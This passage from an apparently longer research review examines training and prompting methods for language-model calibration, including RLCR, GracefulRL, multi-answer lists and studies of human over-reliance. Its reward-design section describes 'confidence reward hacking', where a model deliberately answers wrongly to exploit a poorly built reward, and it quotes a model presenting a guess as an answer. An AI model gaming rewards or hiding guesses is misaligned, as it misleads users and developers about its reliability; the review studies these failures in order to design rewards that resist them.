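| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the training task, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. On the other tasks, accuracy was slightly higher than with RLVR and the calibration error was less than half as large. The ECE on those tasks was still high, at 0.21, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

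The ECE, Brier score and error rate of the ordinary RLVR model are all 0.37 on HotpotQA. On the other tasks, all three are 0.46. A model that wrote "100%" after every answer would get matching figures like these and an AUROC of 0.50, so the RLVR model must have done almost exactly that. RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA compared with the base model, but only because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already far too high. On unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy barely changed, ECE got worse.

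The RLVR model's token probabilities still carried some information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, the average token probability ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. However, the probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, and the RLVR model's stated confidence contained none of this information. The token probabilities are not a dependable signal, since their AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other tasks and was only 0.52 in a separate experiment on mathematics.

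In the second experiment, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and almost the same accuracy. On other subjects, its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR, but its accuracy was about 1.6 points lower. One version, which first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, had the lowest calibration error of all, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

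RLCR changes the reward and also instructs the model to analyse its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by testing the models trained on HotpotQA with and without the analysis.

| Training | Uncertainty analysis | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
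| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking an RLVR model to consider its uncertainty helps only a little and more than doubles the length of its replies. RLCR without the uncertainty analysis keeps most of the benefit with little overhead.

RLCR's stated confidences were still not always consistent across repeated samples. If a question has one right answer, the confidences that a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other tasks, so a model may state high confidence in St Louis in one run and in Chicago in the next. RLCR still came much closer to the limit than RLVR, and weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than counting votes equally.

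### Which rewards a model can exploit

The deliberately wrong answer in the table above is an example of what Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call confidence reward hacking. They give general conditions for preventing it. Let $f(r)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $r$, and $g(r)$ the reward for a wrong one. The model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, or to misstate its confidence, exactly when

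$$\frac{f'(r)}{r-1} = \frac{g'(r)}{r} \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

Here $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the rewards as confidence approaches zero. The equation makes reporting honest confidence the best strategy. The sign condition means higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition ensures that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at very low confidence.

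RLCR only just meets the last condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If developers double the Brier penalty to push harder for calibration, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. The model then earns more by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues report that models exploited rewards of this kind on real question sets, but only on some questions. Rewards that met the conditions resisted this exploitation.

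Ordinary RLVR meets the conditions in a weak sense. It gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, but it also gives it no incentive to report its confidence accurately, because the reward doesn't depend on confidence.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on a threshold $t$. If the threshold varies at random and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above it, its average score is a reward that meets the conditions. RLCR is the special case in which thresholds have density $2(1-t)$, so that low thresholds are more common than high ones. At 60% confidence, for example, a right answer earns

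$$\int_0^{0.6} 2(1-t)\,dt = 0.84$$

which matches the RLCR reward of 1 − 0.4². A model trained with RLCR is therefore preparing for many different penalties at once.

Other choices of thresholds penalise one kind of miscalibration more than another. RLCR penalises errors in both directions equally. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, writing 80% or 40% lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. Under an alternative reward with $f(r) = r$ and $g(r) = r + \ln(1-r)$, writing 80% lowers it by 0.077 and writing 40% lowers it by 0.038. Honest confidence is still best under both rewards, but under the second, a model that cannot judge its chances exactly should err towards lower confidence. Tan and colleagues found in their experiments that models tended to develop the bias that each reward favoured. A developer who considers confident errors especially harmful can therefore choose a reward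 that penalises them more.

### Training models to give up at the right time

A model can learn to give up when it is likely to fail, instead of stating its confidence as a percentage. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model 1 point for success, $c$ points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. In principle, a model trained this way should fall back whenever its chance of success is below $c$.

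In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to teach this. The researchers first tested a small network that could either try to reach the exit of a maze or go to a safe square that was easy to reach. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.1, the network gradually stopped using it. At 0.2 the network had some success but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it went to the safe square every time. Early in training it rarely solved the maze, so the safe square gave more reward on average. The network then stopped attempting the maze and had no successes to learn from. Adding an entropy bonus to keep its behaviour varied did not help.

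Their solution, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\ln p_S + c\,\ln(1 - p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success on a task and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so the model always has a reason to keep trying sometimes. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success and $c$ is 0.8. Under the ordinary reward, the model should never attempt it. Under the new objective, the best policy attempts it a quarter of the time. The model therefore continues to practise and can discover that it has improved.

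The language-model experiment trained two small Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems. The prompt specified how cautious the model should be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and training used the matching value of $c$. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% under ordinary RLVR to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model attempted every problem, it was right on about 21% of them, and the cautious version was right on about 18% of all problems, or two thirds of those it attempted.

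Arora and colleagues also give examples of the models' reasoning. One model trained with ordinary RLVR wrote that it was short of time and would guess that the answer was 1. A user who sees only the final answer would not know it was a guess. A GracefulRL model wrote that it might need more advanced tools and answered "I don't know".

For comparison, models trained with RLCR abstained when their stated confidence was below a cut-off. GracefulRL had more successes for the same number of errors. But GracefulRL doesn't provide a confidence figure with each answer, as RLCR does, so users can't tell a nearly certain answer from one that only just seemed worth attempting.

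### Training a model to follow a requested distribution

A model can also learn to spread its answers in a specified way. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean. They call a model calibrated if its samples match the requested distribution, regardless of whether its factual answers are right.

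One study compared two training methods. The first gives the model the correct probability for every possible next token. For example, if the model is asked for a whole number from 1 to 10, with all ten equally likely and each digit a single token, the first token should be "1" with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 begin with it. After "1", the model should stop half of the time and write "0" the other half. The second method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to imitate them. It needed about ten times as many updates but produced similar results.

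Training covered 24 families of distributions, and the test included 12 that the models had not seen. The error, measured as the distance between the models' samples and the target, typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its original size.

Raising the sampling temperature generally helped less than fine-tuning. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, the original model did better than both fine-tuned versions for only one of the 12 models, the smallest Qwen3. One reason is that temperature cannot change how the options rank by probability. If a request is for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the model answers "heads" 80% of the time, a higher temperature can lower this towards 50% but never below it. High temperatures also produced more replies that were not valid numbers.

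The added spread carried over to requests such as naming a random city. The table compares four of the original models with their versions trained by the first method. It shows how many first tokens account for 90% of the probability, the share of 100 replies that differ from each other, and a combined score on five short tests of general ability.

| Model | First tokens | Different replies | General ability |
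|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 → 536 | 11% → 49% | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 → 63 | 6% → 40% | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 → 289 | 36% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 → 86 | 36% → 19% | 0.48 → 0.46 |

Replies became more varied for eight of the 12 models. Llama-3.2-3B gave fewer different replies even though its first token became less predictable, so spread at one token does not guarantee spread in complete answers. On a separate test that scores both novelty and quality, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct replies but got a lower score.

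The clearest loss of general ability was in arithmetic, where GSM8K scores fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short replies without reasoning may have discouraged the models from working through problems. Learning to produce varied answers on request hardly changed average scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. This is unsurprising, since the training contains no information about which factual answers are right.

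### Which training changes spread and which changes reported confidence

| Training | Spread of answers | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | Narrows as a side effect | Not a target, but close to 100% in the HotpotQA experiment |
| RLVR with an entropy bonus | Stays wider | Not a target |
| Entropy minimisation | Narrows by design | Not a target |
| RLCR and similar rewards | Not a target | Moves closer to accuracy |
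| GracefulRL | Moves from wrong answers to "I don't know" | No figure, only a decision to answer or abstain |
| Training on requested distributions | Widens for most models | Not a target |

Of these methods, only ordinary RLVR has evidence of a change in both columns, and both changes are for the worse. Jin and colleagues measured entropy and Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence, but neither group measured both, so it is unclear whether the loss of spread causes the model to write higher percentages. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities had a high AUROC, so they still held useful information when its written confidence did not. This suggests that written confidence does not always follow token probabilities.

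A calibration reward has the strongest support of these methods when the reader sees only one answer. It directly trains the confidence figure that the reader sees, and it reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks with little change in accuracy. An entropy bonus might also help by keeping alternatives available during training. The two could be combined, but these studies tested them separately.

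## Experiments that keep several hypotheses inside one answer

A model trained with RLCR gives one answer and a calibrated confidence score. Puri and colleagues instead trained models to give several answers, each with its own confidence score. They ran one-answer and three-answer training on the same model, Qwen3-8B, so their experiment is a fairly direct test of whether keeping several hypotheses open makes a model more reliable.

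### Rewarding a list of answers

The model reasons once, weighs several candidates as it does so, and then lists $K$ different answers, usually three. In multi-answer RLVR, the reward is the number of listed answers $a_i$ that belong to the set of accepted answers $Y^*$:

$$R_{\text{RLVR}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]$$

For a question with one right answer, the model earns 1 point if that answer appears anywhere in its list. "St Louis, Chicago, Paris" and "Paris, Chicago, St Louis" earn the same, so this reward gives the model no reason to put its best answer first. A list with a repeated answer earns nothing, which stops the model from writing St Louis three times.

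Multi-answer RLCR adds a confidence $q_i$ for each answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty:

$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = R_{\text{RLVR}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\bigr)^2$$

On questions with one right answer, the model also loses its reward if the confidences add up to more than 1. They may add up to less, since every listed answer could be wrong.

The researchers chose three tasks with different kinds of uncertainty. In DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses count as right. The second task resembles the HotpotQA task from the RLCR experiment, with one right answer per question and one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. The third is MBPP, a set of short programming problems, each with many possible solutions. To compare the models on equal numbers of answers, the researchers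 sampled the one-answer models three times per question.

### More right answers in the list, but not always in first place

| Task | Model | Average correct | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One-answer RLVR | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | Same model, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Multi-answer RLVR | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Evidence removed | One-answer RLVR | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
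| | Same model, asked for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | Multi-answer RLVR | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Coding | One-answer RLVR | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | Same model, asked for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Multi-answer RLVR | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

Puri and colleagues define the "average correct" column as the share of the $K$ answers that are right, but the coding figures go above 1, so they must be the number of right programs out of three. The missing-evidence questions have only one right answer each, so the 0.27 there is presumably the share of lists that contain it.

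On diagnosis, multi-answer training raised average correct from 0.62 to 0.79 and lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The one-answer model's top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42 when it was asked for three diagnoses without further training, so the list format seems to cause the loss. The two measures probably use different standards, because if the first diagnosis were right 42% of the time and all three averaged 79%, the other two would have to be right about 98% of the time. Top-1 accuracy may require a match with one particular disease. The size of the gain in average correct is uncertain, because an appendix gives 0.68 instead of 0.79 for lists of three diagnoses.

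One case is a 61-year-old man with a fever and stabbing chest pain who is coughing up blood. The multi-answer RLCR model listed pulmonary embolism at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. The accepted diagnoses include pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. A doctor shown only the first answer would not have seen either of them.

When evidence was missing, top-1 accuracy stayed at 0.19. Average correct rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but 0.17 is suspiciously low. If one answer picked at random from three samples is right 19% of the time, at least 19% of the sets must contain the right answer. It is safer to compare the two models that wrote lists, where training raised the figure from 0.23 to 0.27.

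Coding improved on both measures, and top-1 accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49. But the one-answer baseline was weak. Qwen3-8B without any of this training reached 0.34 when asked for three programs, so one-answer training did worse than changing the prompt. Puri and colleagues also count two programs as different if their syntax differs. In their example, two of the three "different" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores an intermediate result.

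A list uses fewer tokens than repeated sampling because the model reasons only once. On diagnosis, a list took 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate answers, though a single answer needs only about 400. The multi-answer model also gave more varied answers, with about eight different diagnoses among the 30 it produced per patient, compared with about four among 30 for the one-answer model.

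### Calibration does not require a list

The next table gives the calibration error (ECE) of the top answer.

| Task | One-answer RLVR | One-answer RLCR | Multi-answer RLVR | Multi-answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Evidence removed | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Coding | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Without a calibration reward, having the model list several answers cut the error on diagnosis from 0.34 to 0.16. With the reward, the error was 0.02 when the model gave a single answer and only 0.01 lower when it gave a list. A model can therefore learn to report its uncertainty accurately without naming the alternatives.

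However, neither RLCR model's confidence scores separated its right diagnoses from its wrong ones very well. Both models had a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 43% or 55% of the time, and always gives that figure as its confidence, would score about 0.25. In terms of the split in the theory section, the calibration penalty and the credit for resolution were both close to zero.

When evidence was missing, listing several answers made calibration much worse, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for one-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its confidences add up to 1. Calibrated confidences would have added up to about 0.27 on average, because most lists did not contain the right answer. The model was overconfident at every level, and it gave its top answer about 50% confidence when that answer was right 19% of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute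 this to a strong tendency that reinforcement learning did not remove.

The reward may also have been too weak to break it. In one-answer RLCR, writing 50% for an answer with a 19% chance of being right lowers the reward by (0.50 − 0.19)² ≈ 0.10 points on average. The multi-answer reward divides the squared errors by three, so the same mistake lowers it by only about 0.03, while each right answer still adds a full point.

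On coding, multi-answer RLCR had a lower ECE than the one-answer model (0.37 compared with 0.53), apparently because it was more accurate, not because it expressed more doubt. Adding accuracy and ECE, as in the section on current models, gives an average confidence of about 85% for the multi-answer model and 80% for the one-answer model, so both were still far too confident.

### Leaving room for an answer that is not on the list

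An extra entry for everything else should help if the trouble comes from dividing 100% among too few candidates. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested this in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. Their model lists all the answers it considers possible, adds "None of the above" on open-ended questions, and assigns probabilities that must add up to 100%. If asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, it could assign 50% to St Louis, 20% to Chicago, 5% to Paris and 25% to "None of the above".

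Three small models were trained with the RLCR reward, and any list whose probabilities did not add up to 1 scored −1. The table shows results on open-ended questions from HotpotQA, without its supporting paragraphs, and from a set of clinical cases.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, full distribution | ECE, one answer | ECE, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
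| Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 33.8% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.3% | 33.0% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Here the list clearly improved calibration, with almost no change in accuracy. This conflicts with Puri and colleagues' result on HotpotQA, and the "None of the above" entry is a likely reason. When Wang, Ma and Liu removed that entry from the prompt, calibration error on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50 for an untrained Qwen3-4B, but only from 0.10 to 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

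The one-answer models in this study also had much higher errors than the 0.02 and 0.03 that Puri, Damani and their colleagues reached on their training tasks. Wang, Ma and Liu included tests on unfamiliar questions, where one-answer RLCR is weaker. A distribution may therefore help most when questions differ from those in training.

### Asking for alternatives without training

Training a very large model this way is expensive, but a prompt can request a distribution from any model. Wang, Ma and Liu compared three prompts: one for an answer and its confidence, one for two guesses with a probability each, and one for a full distribution. The results below are again for open-ended questions.

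| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One answer | 67.2% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| | Two guesses | 64.8% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| | Full distribution | 66.9% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One answer | 58.3% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| | Two guesses | 55.8% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| | Full distribution | 57.3% | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The distribution lowered GPT-4.1's calibration error by almost two thirds, and this time the improvement came from lower confidence. Accuracy plus ECE fell from about 95% to 77%, while accuracy hardly changed. Asking for two guesses helped less, partly because nothing limited their combined probability, which came to 110% in one example.

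Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 is useful, but software can also enforce this. Dividing Qwen3-4B's probabilities by their total afterwards gave a lower calibration error than asking the model to make them add up to 1. On open-ended questions, however, the division made the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.68.

On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B did worse when it gave a distribution over answers instead of a single answer. Its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, and its calibration error rose from 0.24 to 0.31. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation arrives at one result and has no natural second candidate. Reinforcement learning reversed both declines, bringing accuracy to 74.0% and calibration error to 0.21.

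### Supplying the alternatives in the question

The person or software asking the question can also supply the alternatives. In psychology experiments, people become less overconfident when they have to consider why another answer might be right. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tried something similar on nine models. Each model first answered factual questions without being given options, then chose from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. It stated its confidence both times.

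| Question set | Model | Accuracy, free → with options | ECE, free → with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.45 → 0.04 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.80 → 0.37 |
| TriviaQA, easier trivia | GPT-4o | 90% → 96% | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 81% | 0.15 → 0.10 |

The calibration gains on SimpleQA are large, but the wrong options probably explain little of them. The list always contained the right answer, which made the question much easier, since random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The models were nearly as confident as before, with GPT-4o's implied confidence falling from about 80% to 77% and Llama's from about 85% to 81%.

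On TriviaQA, calibration got slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. It answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.044 of its ECE of 0.083. The rest must come from underconfidence.

Options can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA, they turned 137 of GPT-4o's right answers into wrong ones, though they turned 1,569 of its failures into right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the figures were 57 and 119. Models also almost stopped declining to answer when they saw options. Gemma 2 9B declined 33% of the SimpleQA questions when it answered freely and 2% when it had options.

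A chatbot user rarely has a list that is certain to contain the right answer. When a model writes its own list, the right answer may be missing, as it was from 73% of the lists in the experiment with removed evidence. Chhikara's test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's own alternatives would correct its confidence.

### Asking for every solution

Some questions have several right answers, and a model told to give all of them has to judge whether its list is complete. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called MuSoBench. In one half, the model has to find every valid course timetable under given constraints. In the other, it has to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 5, the solutions are {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. If a model gives two of them and states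 95% confidence, its recall, the share of solutions it found, is 67%, and it is overconfident by 28 points.

Models that reasoned briefly found few of the timetables but expressed high confidence that they had found them all. Their calibration error was above 0.78 for all three models tested. Models that reasoned at length found more timetables and were less confident, with an error below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but above 0.56 for the open models. For DeepSeek and OpenAI, the brief and the long reasoning came from different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so length alone may not explain the difference.

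Guan and colleagues also tried adding the words "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a brief first answer. The models then found more correct solutions, and a larger share of the solutions they gave were correct, but their overconfidence fell only slightly. Changing the sampling temperature had almost no effect on recall or calibration.

The largest gain in recall came from combining 32 separate attempts by Qwen3-8B and basing the confidence in each solution on how many attempts found it.

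| Method | Timetables: recall | Timetables: ECE | Subsets: recall | Subsets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 0.77 | 21% | 0.68 |
| Attempt with the median confidence | 20% | 0.81 | 33% | 0.72 |
| All solutions from 32 attempts | 50% | 0.64 | 51% | 0.65 |

On the timetable task, keeping every candidate multiplied recall by five, but calibration remained poor. On the subset task, combining attempts lowered precision, the share of given solutions that were correct, from 86% to 73%. Choosing the attempt with the median confidence found more solutions than a single attempt but made calibration worse, so completeness and calibration do not necessarily improve together.

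Guan and colleagues suggest that overconfident models settle too early on one line of thought. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-8B's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, was more widely spread in the middle layers during long reasoning. This is weak evidence about how many hypotheses the model is considering, since it can attend to many tokens while considering a single answer.

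### Asking for a distribution of responses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models for five responses with probabilities in order to get more variety, mainly in creative writing. They trace the lack of variety to the people who rate responses during training, who tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose raters give a response extra credit of $\alpha$ times its log probability under the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then leads to

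$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the real quality of response $y$, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model close to the base model. For example, three equally good jokes might have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the trained model tells them with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as if the temperature had been set to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and got 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

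According to Zhang and colleagues, their prompt made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, without reducing factual accuracy. When they asked models directly to name a US state, the answers were mostly California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text. This match is calibration in the sense of the hallucination theorems, but it does not show that the written probabilities match accuracy.

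The written probabilities may not be needed for variety either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all answers, on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.4% coverage for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the Verbalized Sampling prompt.

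### Commitment to a first answer

A model that writes one answer early has that answer in its context for the rest of the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects the final answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave Gemma 3 12B two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. A second message asked for a final answer and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Some of these messages included advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy.

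This comparison is possible because a language model has no record of its first answer beyond the text, whereas a person asked to hide theirs would still remember it.

| Second message | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Overconfidence, no advice | 0 points | 21 points |
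| Overconfidence, opposing advice | −30 points | 9 points |

When the model received no advice and could see its first answer, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was 21 points too high. The researchers had already corrected the confidence figures by temperature scaling, and these were almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. A correction fitted on first answers can therefore fail once the model has seen its own answer.

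The researchers gave the model a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of one option and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

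$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

When its first answer was hidden, the model changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as the rule implies. A drop of that size would leave it about 37% sure. Advice that agreed with the model had roughly the right effect. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. o1-preview also stuck to its first answer when it could see it, but it did not provide the probabilities needed to test the rest.

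These results give a reason to compare candidates before naming a favourite, because seeing an answer written down is enough to make the model more confident in it. However, Kumaran and colleagues tested single answers, not lists, and a visible list might also give its first entry an undeserved advantage.

### Using hypotheses to choose medical tests

Doctors keep several diagnoses open partly because it helps them decide what to test next. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) built a system with two agents. At each step, one agent names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The other reads this and either orders a test or gives a final diagnosis. Both agents run on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the system uses records from 2,400 real patients, each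 with one of four abdominal diseases.

| System | Accuracy, average of four diseases | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no training | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| With hypothesis agent, no training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained, without hypothesis agent | 78.5% | $1,410 |
| Trained, with hypothesis agent | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained, with hypothesis agent and a penalty for cost | 81.3% | $1,296 |

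After training, adding the hypothesis agent raised accuracy by almost four points, mostly through better diagnosis of pancreatitis. It also raised the cost by $18 per patient, so it did not make testing more efficient. The saving came from the penalty for expensive tests. Before training, the version with the hypothesis agent was ten points less accurate than the standard agent, so stating a hypothesis does not help if the hypothesis is poor.

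The gain after training may have another cause. The hypothesis agent learned from the correct diagnoses, and because the two agents share one model, this extra training may have improved the second agent directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues could offer the system only tests that doctors had ordered for each patient, which limits how far it could depart from the doctors' choices.

Most importantly, the first agent passes on only its leading diagnosis. If it rates appendicitis 6 out of 10, the second agent knows there is doubt, but not whether the main alternative is an inflamed gallbladder, for which ultrasound is the standard test, or diverticulitis. A list like the ones Puri and colleagues trained their model to write would supply that information. Comparing the two formats on the same patients would show whether naming the alternatives leads to better choices of test.

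## Studies of people who read confident and uncertain answers

An accurate confidence figure prevents an error only if the reader acts on it, and readers can ignore doubt or overreact to it. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 out of 100 answers right and readers accept 90% of its answers. The table shows what two hypothetical warnings might do.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
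| No warning | 63 | 27 |
| The same warning on every answer | 42 | 18 |
| A warning mainly on wrong answers | 60 | 12 |

The general warning lowers acceptance to 60% for all answers. Readers accept 9 fewer errors, but they also reject 21 more right answers. A useful experiment has to record both accepted errors and rejected right answers, because the warning would look like a success if researchers counted only the accepted errors.

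### A chatbot that is usually wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how plain answers affect people who can say they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some of them could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

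In one of the five experiments, people without the chatbot declined to answer 44% of the questions and people with access to it declined 3%, the largest drop of the five. Two of the researchers classified the replies by hand. They counted blanks, "I don't know" and random typing as declining, and a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

The next table covers two later experiments that also recorded accuracy. People chose whether to ask the chatbot in the first experiment and were shown its answer automatically in the second. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

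| Experiment | Payment | Chatbot | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | no | no | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| | no | yes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| | yes | no | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| | yes | yes | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Automatic advice | no | no | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| | no | yes | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| | yes | no | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| | yes | yes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The chatbot led people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank, but it also lowered the share of right answers, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right without it. Payment made people a little more careful, but under the payment rule, those who could request advice would still lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without a chatbot.

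The scoring may slightly exaggerate the loss of accuracy. For the question about which vehicle a character drives, the answer key accepts "a car". Someone who guessed that got a point, while someone who copied the chatbot's "Fiat 500" presumably did not.

Only one of the experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence, which participants rated from 0 to 100 for each answer. Without payment, those who had no chatbot gave an average rating of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot gave an average rating of 75.9 and got 10% right. If the ratings are read as percentages, access to the chatbot increased overconfidence from about 2 percentage points to 66.

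Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and someone whose usual chatbot is right about most films might reasonably have trusted this one. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) also did better on these questions, often answering correctly, though all three failed on the vehicle.

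People can also become overconfident when the advice helps them. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, about 500 people did better on a task with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how certain the chatbot sounded. Their results show how far people will follow an answer that gives no sign of doubt, but not whether "I'm not sure" would have led them to leave more questions blank.

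### Confidence that readers infer for themselves

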